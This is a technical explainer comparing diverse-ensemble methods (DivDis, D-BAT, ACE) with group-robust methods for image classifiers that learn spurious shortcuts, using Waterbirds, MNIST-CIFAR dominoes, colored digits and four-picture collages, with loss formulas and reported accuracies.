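# How diverse ensembles score on spurious-correlation benchmarks

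## Spurious correlations, worst-group accuracy and the methods compared

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the correct label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. A classifier that learns the pattern does well as long as the pattern holds. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many images of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It then misses untreated patients, who are the ones doctors most need it to find.

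Most of the remedies are *group-robust methods*, which give more weight to the rare training examples that break the pattern (a collapsed lung with no drain) or retrain part of the network on them. A newer family, the diversify-then-disambiguate methods, instead trains an ensemble of classifiers. Each classifier fits the labeled data, while a training penalty makes them disagree on unlabeled data. A little further information then determines which one to keep. Lee and colleagues called their version DivDis. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduced D-BAT at about the same time, and *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) later introduced ACE.

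### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Waterbirds is the benchmark most commonly used to test these methods. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear against a forest. The background is therefore the *spurious attribute*, or shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in training but is not the intended basis for it.

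A *group* is all the examples that share one combination of label and spurious attribute. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups of very unequal size. In the table, the "background only" column shows what a hypothetical classifier would score using only the background. The last column shows the test accuracy that *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports for a real network after ordinary training.

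| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Background only | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 72.6% |

(Readers who check these counts will find them with the bird types swapped in Lee and colleagues' paper and in Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Liu and colleagues put waterbirds at 23% of the training images, which fits only the assignment in the table.)

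*Average accuracy* is the share of all test images that a classifier gets right. *Worst-group accuracy* is its accuracy on whichever group it handles worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(f)=\min_{g}\;P\big(f(x)=y \mid (x,y)\in g\big)$$

On a test set with 100 images from each group, the background-only classifier gets the 200 images with matching backgrounds right and the 200 with mismatched backgrounds wrong. Its average accuracy is 50% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Random guessing would score about 50% on both measures, so a worst-group accuracy far below 50% on a two-way task means that the shortcut makes the classifier do worse than guessing on that group. The classifier gets 95% of the training images right (4,555 of 4,795), so its training accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

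The real Waterbirds test set has more landbirds than waterbirds, but half the images of each kind of bird show water and half show land, so the background-only classifier still gets 50% average accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues instead report an average that weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the *training* set. Under this convention, the background-only classifier averages 95%. The ordinary network in the table averages 97.3%, against 72.6% on its worst group.

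### When the training data contain no counterexample

In standard Waterbirds the correlation is *incomplete*. The background doesn't match the bird in 240 training images, and a method that finds these images can learn from them. Removing them makes the correlation *complete*, meaning that the spurious attribute matches the label in every training example. Lee and colleagues made complete-correlation versions of three benchmarks by keeping only the majority groups in the training data. They marked these versions "CC", as in Waterbirds-CC, while other papers use "100%".

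Kirichenko and colleagues trained ordinary networks on Waterbirds at three strengths of correlation, and worst-group accuracy fell sharply as the correlation strengthened. It was 91.9% when the background carried no information about the bird, 73.8% when the background matched the bird in the usual 95% of training images, and 38.4% when there were no counterexamples. A classifier that used only the background would score 0%, so even without counterexamples the networks' predictions depended partly on the bird. These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

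Under complete correlation the labeled training set, or *source data*, cannot favor one feature over the other. Lee and colleagues put the point in terms of a set of near-optimal functions. For a data distribution $p$, a class of possible classifiers $\mathcal{F}$ and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, the set is

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f)\le \varepsilon\},$$

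where $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ is the expected loss of $f$ on $p$. If every waterbird is on water and every landbird on land, then a perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier both belong to this set, even at $\varepsilon=0$. They give the same answer on every source image. More source images would not separate them, and neither would a validation set held out from the source, because the two would agree there too.

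When the training data don't favor one feature over another, a classifier tends to rely on whichever is easier to learn, as *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) found. In its experiments with colored digits, a correlation between color and digit badly hurt networks trained to recognize the digit but had almost no effect on networks trained to recognize the color. Researchers call this tendency *simplicity bias*. It helps when the intended feature is the simpler one, but users can't count on that being the case.

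The diverse-ensemble methods therefore bring in *target data*: inputs from the distribution on which the classifier will eventually have to perform, without labels. A picture of a duck in a bamboo forest does not reveal which classifier is right. It does reveal that there are two classifiers to choose between, since one outputs "waterbird" and the other "landbird". How often such pictures turn up matters a good deal, and Daniels and colleagues call their frequency the *mix rate*. For an intended feature $C_1$ and a shortcut $C_2$, it is

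$$r=P_{x\sim p_T}\big(C_1(x)\neq C_2(x)\big),$$

the share of target inputs on which the two features give different answers. Some papers report a "spurious ratio" instead, which equals $1-r$. The balanced Waterbirds validation set, which Lee and colleagues use as target data, has a mix rate of 50%. (Their own term "mix ratio" is a different quantity. It describes how far the *source* data depart from complete correlation.)

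### Three penalties that make classifiers disagree

A *head* is one classifier in the ensemble. In DivDis the heads are output layers on one shared network, while D-BAT trains a separate network for each head. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all fit every head to the source data with cross-entropy loss, which is small when a head gives the correct label a high probability. They differ in the loss term they add for the target inputs.

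**DivDis** minimizes the mutual information between the predictions of each pair of heads:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\;\|\;p(\hat y_i)\otimes p(\hat y_j)\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the joint distribution of the two heads' predictions over the target inputs with the distribution they would have if they were independent. One head's prediction on a target image should not help predict the other's.

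In Waterbirds, for example, about 40% of the target images are landbirds on land, 40% landbirds on water, 10% waterbirds on land and 10% waterbirds on water. A head that classifies the bird perfectly outputs "landbird" for 80% of the images on either background, and one that classifies the background perfectly outputs "landbird" for half the images of either bird type. Their predictions are therefore independent, and the penalty is zero. Two perfect background heads would incur a penalty of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, whether they were identical or exact opposites. Opposite heads disagree on every image but use the same feature, which is why Lee and colleagues did not simply reward disagreement.

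Mutual information has a loophole. A head that outputs "landbird" for every target image is independent of any other head, and so it incurs no penalty at all. DivDis closes the loophole with a second term that keeps each head's overall label proportions plausible,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\;\|\;p(y)\big),$$

where the user supplies $p(y)$. The label proportions of the source data can serve if the target is likely to have similar ones. The full objective adds the pieces with two adjustable weights:

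$$\sum_i\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(f_i)+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{j\neq i}\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the source data.

**D-BAT** penalizes agreement directly. For a target input $\tilde x$, write $p_{h}^{(1)}$ for the probability that model $h$ gives to label 1, and $p_h^{(0)}$ for label 0. The penalty is

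$$\mathcal{A}_{\tilde x}(h_1,h_2)=-\log\Big(p_{h_1}^{(0)}\,p_{h_2}^{(1)}+p_{h_1}^{(1)}\,p_{h_2}^{(0)}\Big).$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models would disagree if each sampled its label from its predicted probabilities. If both give "waterbird" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 1.71. If one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1, the penalty falls to about 0.20. Pagliardini and colleagues first tried to train the two models together and found this unstable, so D-BAT trains them one after another. The first model, $h_1$, gets ordinary training, and the second then minimizes its loss on the source data plus $\alpha$ times its agreement with the trained $h_1$ on the target data.

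Pagliardini and colleagues also proved a result for an idealized case in which two binary features predict the label equally well in the source data and the first model uses only one of them. The second model that best satisfies the D-BAT objective then uses only the other feature. The proof depends on unlabeled data that contain the features in combinations missing from the source. The paper lists as a limitation that, outside the theorem, a new shortcut can also satisfy the objective. If telling source images from target images is easier than learning a second feature, the second model can learn that distinction, match $h_1$ on the source and contradict it on the target. The penalty also covers every target input, including those where a good bird classifier and a good background classifier should agree, such as a duck on a lake.

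**ACE** asks for disagreement only on the inputs where the heads already disagree most. With two heads, whose parameters are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the loss on the target data is

$$\mathcal{L}_T=\frac{1}{k_{(0,1)}}\sum_{i\in \text{TopK}(0,1)}\big[\ell(0\mid x_i,\theta_1)+\ell(1\mid x_i,\theta_2)\big]+\frac{1}{k_{(1,0)}}\sum_{j\in \text{TopK}(1,0)}\big[\ell(1\mid x_j,\theta_1)+\ell(0\mid x_j,\theta_2)\big],$$

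where $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood, small when a head gives the stated label a high probability. For every target image in a batch, the algorithm computes the probability that head 1 outputs 0 while head 2 outputs 1. It takes the $k$ images with the highest values and trains the heads on them as if those outputs were the true labels. It does the same for the opposite pattern, and the remaining images contribute nothing to the loss.

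$k$ comes from a *mix rate lower bound*, the minimum share of target inputs on which the user assumes the features differ. With 64 target images in a batch and a bound of 0.5, ACE by default selects 16 images for each pattern of disagreement. This suits datasets where the two patterns are equally common. In Waterbirds, only about 10% of target images are waterbirds on land, or 6 in a batch of 64, so 16 would be far too many. For imbalanced datasets like this, Daniels and colleagues pool the two patterns and take the strongest disagreements overall. They also raise the bound gradually from zero during training, so the earliest updates use only the clearest cases. In their results, "ACE 0.1" and "ACE 0.5" are versions with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5.

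Daniels and colleagues show that the correct pair of heads minimizes the ACE loss whenever the true mix rates are at or above the assumed bounds, but minimizes the DivDis and D-BAT losses at only one mix rate each.

### Choosing a head

If this training works, one head classifies by the bird and another by the background, but the source data still provide no basis for choosing between them. Lee and colleagues offer three ways to decide which to keep.

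Lee and colleagues use active querying by default. It ranks the target inputs by how far apart the heads' predictions are, $\sum_{i\neq j}|f_i(x)-f_j(x)|$, and a person labels the few at the top. The method then selects the head with the highest accuracy on those inputs. Lee and colleagues normally use 16 labels, but a single label was enough in a test on images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. In random querying, people label target inputs drawn at random. They can do this before training starts, but some of the labeling is wasted because, with a mix rate of 50%, about half the labels go to images on which two good heads agree.

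The remaining option needs no target labels. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the image regions that most affect a head's output. If one head's map highlights the bird and another's highlights the trees, a person can choose between the heads from a single source image. This works when the two features occupy different parts of the image, but it would be harder with color and shape, which share the same pixels.

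The selection method affects how many labels are needed but does not change the heads, so querying cannot recover the intended feature if no head has learned it. Pagliardini and colleagues pick the better of two D-BAT models by validation accuracy. In their main comparison, Daniels and colleagues match heads to features using labeled test data. This *oracle selection* shows what the ensemble contains, but a user with only a handful of labels may get a worse result.

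### Ordinary training and the group-robust methods

**ERM** (empirical risk minimization) is ordinary training. It minimizes the average loss over the source data, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$, and needs only class labels. When 95% of the images have backgrounds that match their class, a classifier can greatly reduce the average loss by using the background.

**Group DRO** (distributionally robust optimization), from Sagawa and colleagues, replaces the overall average with the average loss of the worst group:

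$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\,\bar\ell_g(\theta),$$

where $\bar\ell_g(\theta)$ is the average loss of a classifier with parameters $\theta$ over the training examples in group $g$.

During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high loss. It needs a group label for every training example, so someone must record each bird's background as well as its type. It also needs strong regularization or early stopping, because a large network can otherwise fit every training image perfectly. The worst group's training loss is then near zero, which leaves the method little to correct.

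**JTT** (Just Train Twice), from Liu and colleagues, finds difficult examples without group labels on the training set. It trains an ERM model for a limited number of epochs, collects the training examples the model gets wrong, and then trains a second model with those examples repeated many times. On Waterbirds, the collected errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Liu and colleagues did use group labels on a smaller validation set to choose how long to train the first model and how often to repeat its errors.

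**LfF** (Learning from Failure), from Nam and colleagues, trains two networks side by side. One uses a loss that emphasizes the examples it already finds easy, which deepens its reliance on the shortcut. The other gives each example the weight

$$W(x)=\frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\text{CE}(f_D(x),y)},$$

where CE is cross-entropy loss, $f_B$ the deliberately biased network and $f_D$ the one that the user will keep. The weight approaches 1 when the biased network does badly on an example and the other does not. LfF needs no labels of the spurious attribute for training, though Liu and colleagues tuned it on group-labeled validation data when they ran it as a comparison for JTT.

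Group DRO, JTT and LfF rely on training examples that break the spurious correlation, and a completely correlated training set has none. Without the 240 mismatched images, Group DRO can only balance waterbirds on water against landbirds on land. JTT can still collect errors and LfF can still find hard examples, but none of these will show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water.

**DFR** (deep feature reweighting), from Kirichenko and colleagues, gets its counterexamples from a small separate dataset in which all groups are equally common. It trains a network by ERM, discards the last layer, and fits a new one to that dataset by logistic regression. The dataset needs group labels, and in the main experiments it comes from the validation data. The method rests on the finding that ERM networks trained on Waterbirds learned the bird features, but their last layer gave the background too much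 weight. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain gray, networks from ordinary Waterbirds training reached 93.7% on their worst group, and networks trained without any counterexamples reached 94%. This diagnosis may not hold everywhere, since a new last layer can use only the features that reach it. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on features selected from all the layers, and worst-group accuracy rose significantly on several standard benchmarks.

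## Dominoes and colored digits

A Waterbirds score depends on how well the network recognizes birds, how much it relies on the background, and what it had already learned from ImageNet. Domino scores are easier to interpret. A domino is two small pictures joined into one image, and in the training data either picture is enough to predict the label.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built the version that later papers copied. Half of each image is a handwritten digit from MNIST, and the other half is a small color photograph from CIFAR-10. In the 50,000 training images, one class always pairs a zero with a car and the other always pairs a one with a truck, so the digit and the vehicle are perfectly correlated.

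To turn this into a test of shortcut learning, researchers treat the vehicle as the intended feature and pair each test vehicle with a random digit. Half the test dominoes then keep the training pattern, and half show a zero with a truck or a one with a car. A classifier that uses only the digit therefore has a worst-group accuracy of 0% and an average accuracy of 50%, like the background-only classifier on Waterbirds. The papers in this section mostly report average accuracy, so 50% is the baseline.

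### Why ordinary training uses the digit

Pagliardini and colleagues point out that the pixels in the middle of the picture are enough to tell a zero from a one, since a one has ink there and a zero doesn't. No such pixels distinguish cars from trucks. Shah and colleagues made this comparison precise by defining a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that classifies as well as possible using that feature alone.

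To find out which half a trained network uses, they shuffled one half among the test images and left the other in place. A fall in accuracy to 50% means the network depends on the shuffled half, and no change means it doesn't use that half. They tested four standard image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121). All four classified the original dominoes perfectly, and shuffling the vehicles had no effect on their outputs. A GoogLeNet trained on the cars and trucks alone reached 95.4%, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

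Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer of $k$ units. Their artificial data have $d$ coordinates. The first is $1$ or $-1$ depending on the class, so a single threshold separates the classes. The second is $0$ for one class and either $-1$ or $1$ for the other, so it takes two thresholds. The rest are noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights from these coordinates to hidden unit $j$ satisfy, with high probability,

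$$|w_{1j}|\approx\frac{2}{\sqrt{k}},\qquad |w_{2j}|=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right).$$

The weight on the simple coordinate is larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$, and the weight on the second coordinate has barely moved from its random starting value. If the values $-1$ and $1$ are equally common, the second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so a small change to its weight doesn't reduce the loss at the start of training. Changing the weight on the simple coordinate reduces the loss immediately, and once the loss is small, the model learns little more.

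This preference can even lower accuracy. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple coordinate so that it could predict at most 95% of labels, while every other coordinate could predict all of them. The networks still relied only on the noisy coordinate and scored about 95% on test data. Ensembles of independently trained networks had the same problem, because networks with different random starts still learned the same feature.

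Ordinary training may also erase the harder feature. *Last Layer Re-Training*, discussed above, found that Waterbirds networks still contained usable bird features after training, but networks trained on dominoes may not keep the vehicle features. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proposes that when simple features classify the training set perfectly, a network effectively loses the others, including those provided by its random initial weights. A ResNet-18 trained on dominoes for that paper scored about 99% when judged by the digit labels. The evidence that it had lost the vehicle features is only suggestive. If it had, retraining its last layer on balanced data would not bring them back.

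### DivDis on MNIST-CIFAR

Lee and colleagues trained DivDis with two heads on the completely correlated dominoes. For unlabeled target data, they randomly paired validation images from both collections, which gives a mix rate of 50%. The selected head identified the vehicle correctly in over 75% of target dominoes. ERM, JTT and Group DRO each scored about 50%.

That is clear evidence that DivDis found something in the vehicle half, but the average doesn't show how much. A head could score 75% by getting 75% of every group right, or by getting every matched domino right and guessing on the mismatched ones. The second head would have a worst-group accuracy of about 50%, which would make it much less useful.

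Lee and colleagues then added counterexamples to the source data in steps, measured by a mix ratio. The ratio is 0 when the correlation is complete and 1 when the source data has the same distribution as the target, where half the dominoes are mismatched. As the ratio rises, the other methods catch up with DivDis, and near 1 they score about the same. This is what one would expect if they do worse at 0 because the source data has no counterexamples.

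DivDis doesn't escape the need for labeled counterexamples altogether, but it needs very few. With active querying, the one label mentioned earlier was enough to find the head with the higher vehicle accuracy. With random querying, Lee and colleagues needed about 32 labels. They also derived a general guarantee for random querying. To pick the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to label

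$$m=\frac{2(\log 2N-\log\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

target images, where $\Delta$ is the accuracy gap between the best head and the runner-up. For two heads at 75% and 50%, and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 140 labels. The formula has to cover the worst case, and in practice a quarter of that number sufficed.

The dominoes are also well suited to choosing a head by heat map. On a randomly chosen source image, Grad-CAM highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other, although both heads gave the same label. Six more images showed the same split.

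### D-BAT on dominoes

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on the same pairing of digits with cars and trucks, and on an easier one that replaces the vehicles with coats and dresses from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale clothing images. They used small LeNet-style convolutional networks, trained two models in each run and averaged the results over five runs. They chose between the two models using labeled validation images in which the shortcut was random, which is more help than DivDis had.

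They also tried two sources of unlabeled data. In the favorable case, the data came from the test distribution. In the other, the digits were still zeros and ones, but the second picture showed either clothing other than coats and dresses or CIFAR-10 photographs of anything except cars and trucks, so its categories appeared in neither the training nor the test set. The table also includes their results on colored digits, which are discussed next.

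| Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Chance | ERM | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Fashion | Test distribution | 50% | 52.9 ± 0.1 | 94.8 ± 0.3 |
| MNIST-Fashion | Other clothing | 50% | 52.9 ± 0.1 | 89.0 ± 0.6 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Test distribution | 50% | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 73.3 ± 1.2 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Other photographs | 50% | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 58.0 ± 0.6 |
| Colored digits 0–9 | Test distribution | 10% | 12.3 ± 0.7 | 90.2 ± 3.7 |
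| Colored digits 0–4 | Colored digits 5–9 | 20% | 27.1 ± 2.8 | 90.1 ± 1.9 |

D-BAT nearly solves the clothing task and loses only about 6 points when the unlabeled pictures show the wrong garments. On the vehicle task, its score is less than halfway from chance to perfect, and it falls to only 8 points above chance when the unlabeled photographs are the wrong ones.

Some of the shortfall on vehicles may come from the network. The natural baseline is the same LeNet trained on dominoes with random digits, which would have no shortcut to use, but Pagliardini and colleagues don't report one. The 95.4% from Shah and colleagues comes from a much larger network trained only on the photographs, so it shows that the photographs contain enough information but not that a LeNet could extract it. For DivDis, the closest result to this baseline is the end point of Lee and colleagues' sweep, where the source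 data have the target distribution. The reported accuracies of "over 75%" for DivDis and 73.3% for D-BAT don't establish which method is better, because the two groups ran separate experiments and chose their heads in different ways.

The mix rate could also be holding D-BAT back, since its penalty also covers the half of the target dominoes that are matched. The clothing dominoes have the same mix rate, however, and D-BAT reached 94.8% on them. The penalty on matched images can't be the whole explanation, although it may do more damage when the second feature is hard to learn. (Later experiments varied the mix rate on dominoes directly.)

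The drop from 73.3% to 58.0% is easier to understand. A second model can contradict the first on a picture of a zero with a frog without learning how cars differ from trucks, because it only needs a rule that reverses the digit-based answer whenever the photograph isn't a vehicle. This is the new shortcut described earlier as a limitation of D-BAT. Pagliardini and colleagues found that larger networks were more prone to it and had to use smaller values of $\alpha$, the weight on the disagreement penalty, for them than for the LeNets. Across all their experiments, they chose values from 1 down to one millionth.

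### Color and shape

Colored digits lack the convenience of dominoes, where the two features sit in different places. In Pagliardini and colleagues' version, each digit has its own color in the training set, so all the ones are pink and all the fives are orange. The test digits have random colors, and the shape determines the correct label. ERM scores 12.3%, just above the 10% that a pure color classifier would get, and D-BAT scores 90.2%.

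The theorem by Pagliardini and colleagues mentioned earlier refers to these two features. The proof can be shown with only two digits, one and five. Let the color variable $C$ be 1 for pink and 0 for orange, the shape variable $S$ be 1 for the shape of a one and 0 for the shape of a five, and the label $Y$ be 1 for "one" and 0 for "five". The source data consist of equal numbers of pink ones and orange fives. The first model has learned color, so $P_1(Y=1\mid C,S)=C$.

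The unlabeled data contain the two missing combinations in equal numbers. On a pink five, the first model is certain of "one", so the probability that the two models disagree is just the probability that the second model outputs "five". On an orange one, the first model is certain of "five", and the probability of disagreement is the probability that the second model outputs "one". The average penalty is therefore

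$$\tfrac12\Big[-\log P_2(Y{=}0\mid C{=}1,S{=}0)\;-\;\log P_2(Y{=}1\mid C{=}0,S{=}1)\Big].$$

It reaches its minimum of zero when both probabilities are 1. The labeled data determine the second model's predictions on the remaining two combinations.

| Image | First model (color) | Second model | What determines the second model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink one | "one" | "one" | Label in the source data |
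| Orange five | "five" | "five" | Label in the source data |
| Pink five | "one" | "five" | Disagreement penalty |
| Orange one | "five" | "one" | Disagreement penalty |

The second model's answers follow the shape in every row, so $P_2(Y=1\mid C,S)=S$.

This depends mostly on two assumptions. One is that every unlabeled image is mismatched, which means a mix rate of 100%. If the unlabeled data also contained pink images of the digit one, the penalty would push the second model to call them something other than "one", which would contradict the labeled data. The ten-digit experiment nearly meets this assumption, because a random choice among ten colors misses the digit's own color about 90% of the time. Dominoes, with a mix rate of 50%, are much further from meeting it.

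The theorem's other assumption is that there are only two labels. With two, a model that contradicts the color has only one answer left, the correct one. With ten, a model that contradicts the color on a pink five can still output any of nine digits. Pagliardini and colleagues' multi-class penalty doesn't favor any of the nine, because it sets apart the class that one model predicts, groups all the others together, and then applies the two-label formula. The theorem therefore doesn't predict the 90.2%. The second model probably learns to use shape because it is the easiest remaining feature that fits the labeled digits.

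The last row of the earlier table shows the test with different unlabeled data. Pagliardini and colleagues removed the digits 5 to 9 from the training and test sets and used them, in random colors, as the unlabeled data. That leaves five classes and raises chance from 10% to 20%, so ERM's rise from 12.3% to 27.1% is mostly due to the easier task. D-BAT's score stays at 90%, which covers 88% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, down from 89% with ten classes. D-BAT's gain held up far better here than on MNIST-CIFAR, where changing the unlabeled pictures wiped out most of it. Unfamiliar digits seem to be a good enough substitute for familiar ones, whereas photographs of frogs seem to be a poor substitute for photographs of trucks.

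Several other datasets are also called Colored MNIST, and their scores aren't directly comparable. The best known comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) by Arjovsky and colleagues. It has two classes, low digits and high digits, and a quarter of its labels are deliberately wrong. Even a model that recognized every digit by its shape could score only 75%, so 70% would be excellent on this dataset but poor on Pagliardini and colleagues' version.

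Papers on group-robust methods often use yet another version of colored digits. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) group the digits into five pairs, such as 0 with 1, and give each pair its own color in 99.5% of the 54,000 training images. The other 0.5% includes about 13 images for each of the 20 mismatched groups. Group DRO's average accuracy in their comparison, 90.6%, is not directly comparable to D-BAT's 90.2%, because Group DRO had about 270 labeled counterexamples to learn from and D-BAT's training set had none. The paper's main score is worst-group accuracy, which is 78.5% for Group DRO, 74.5% for JTT and 0% for ERM. Pagliardini and colleagues report no worst-group accuracy for colored digits.

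### Rival methods with no counterexamples

Pagliardini and colleagues state that a range of earlier methods fail under complete correlation. They tested some of these methods and relied on reasoning alone for the others. Their argument against JTT and LfF is the one given earlier. Lee and colleagues' results on dominoes support it for JTT, but neither group ran LfF on dominoes.

Like DivDis, maximum classifier discrepancy, a 2018 method by Saito and colleagues, makes two heads disagree on unlabeled data. The argument against it is that it first trains a shared network on the source data, then freezes that network while the heads learn to disagree. If the network has already become insensitive to the harder feature, the heads can use only the easier one. DivDis also has a shared network but keeps training it together with the heads, so the disagreement penalty can change which features reach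 them.

For the methods they ran, Pagliardini and colleagues built a third kind of domino, with a zero or one above a seven or nine. One method, proposed by Zhang and colleagues in 2021, searches for an unbiased subnetwork inside an ordinary trained network. The subnetworks it found were no better than chance on the lower digit, presumably because the full network had never learned to recognize it. Another method, asymmetric tri-training, proposed by Saito and colleagues in 2017, uses a penalty to push the weights of two classifiers apart, but two networks with very different weights can still compute the same function of the same digit. It failed at all four penalty strengths that Pagliardini and colleagues tried.

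Pagliardini and colleagues also compared the D-BAT and DivDis penalties on points in a plane. The labeled points lie in two opposite quadrants, so a vertical line and a horizontal line both separate the classes. When the first classifier is the horizontal line, D-BAT's penalty selects the vertical line as the second, while DivDis's penalty, mutual information, selects a diagonal. They conclude that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity.

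The result depends on the unlabeled points, which they placed only in the two empty quadrants. The horizontal and vertical lines give opposite answers at every point there, and mutual information penalizes opposite answers as heavily as identical ones. In Lee and colleagues' version of the problem, the unlabeled points cover all four quadrants, so the two lines' answers are independent, and DivDis finds two heads that rely on different coordinates. Each paper tested its penalty at the mix rate that favors it.

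The remaining rival needs no unlabeled data at all. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train many classifiers at once and penalize them for being sensitive to the same parts of the input. The measure of sensitivity is the *input gradient*, which gives the change in a classifier's output for a small change in each input value. For two classifiers $g_1$ and $g_2$ at a training point $h$, the penalty is the dot product

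$$\delta_{g_1,g_2}(h)=\nabla_h g_1^{\star}(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_2^{\star}(h),$$

where $g^\star$ is the score of the classifier's top class. The training objective adds this up over all pairs of classifiers and all training points, and combines it with the usual classification loss. If both classifiers respond to the digit's pixels in the same way, the product is large. If one responds only to the digit and the other only to the vehicle, their gradients don't overlap and the product is zero.

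The connection with unfamiliar data comes from a first-order approximation. Near a training point $h^{\text{tr}}$, a classifier's output is about

$$g(h)\approx g(h^{\text{tr}})+(h-h^{\text{tr}})\cdot\nabla g^{\star}(h^{\text{tr}}).$$

Fitting the labels forces all the classifiers to have nearly the same first term. The penalty makes their second terms differ, so their predictions should differ more as the input gets farther from the training data.

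Pagliardini and colleagues tried this with two classifiers on their digit-over-digit dominoes. With a strong penalty, neither classifier learned either digit well. With settings that kept training accuracy high, accuracy on the lower digit improved only slightly. D-BAT's second model did well on both training accuracy and lower-digit accuracy. Two classifiers is a harsh test, though, since Teney and colleagues used up to 96, and Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that more might have helped.

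### Collages with four features

Most of the experiments so far use two heads and have one shortcut and one intended feature. Real images may offer many ways to predict a label. To test this, Teney and colleagues built a dataset of images that each arrange four small pictures in a square: an MNIST digit, a street-view house number from SVHN, a garment from Fashion-MNIST and a vehicle from CIFAR-10. Each picture comes from one of two classes, and in training all four predict the label. In each of the four test sets, a different picture predicts the label and the other three are random, so a classifier's scores show which picture it uses.

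The upper bounds in the table below come from the same small network, trained four times on collages in which only one picture was informative. Every other row shows the best score any model in the collection achieved on each test set. This oracle selection is done separately for each column, and no single classifier achieves a whole row. The DivDis results are from Lee and colleagues, who gave the method unlabeled collages with the four pictures paired at random.

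| Method | Digit (MNIST) | House number (SVHN) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Vehicle (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| 32 networks, ordinary training | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| Teney and colleagues, 8 models | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| Teney and colleagues, 16 models | 96.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 |
| Teney and colleagues, 96 models | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
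| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |

Thirty-two ordinary networks with different random seeds all use only the digit. Both diversity methods do better. Averaged over the four columns, DivDis with four heads reaches 73.5%, about the same as 8 or 16 of Teney and colleagues' models (73.7% and 72.9%). Its heads share everything but the output layer, so it has 3,496 parameters, compared with 27,152 for eight separate models. When Lee and colleagues made 16 of Teney and colleagues' models share their weights in the same way, the models learned only the digit.

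DivDis compares less favorably with Lee and colleagues' own reimplementation of the rival method. The 16 separate models in that reimplementation scored 86.3% on house numbers and 60.8% on vehicles, well above DivDis, and nearly the same as DivDis on the other two pictures. The published score of 72.1% on house numbers had a standard deviation of 10.3 points over five runs, so differences of this size between experiments aren't surprising.

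The scores depend on the number of heads. With two heads, one scores 98.1% on digits, so it must use almost nothing else. The 66.5% on house numbers and the 62.5% on clothing must then both come from the other head, which has blended the two features. A user who wanted a clothing classifier would get one that also relies on the house number. Four heads raise the house-number and clothing scores, but in practice nobody knows in advance how many features a dataset has.

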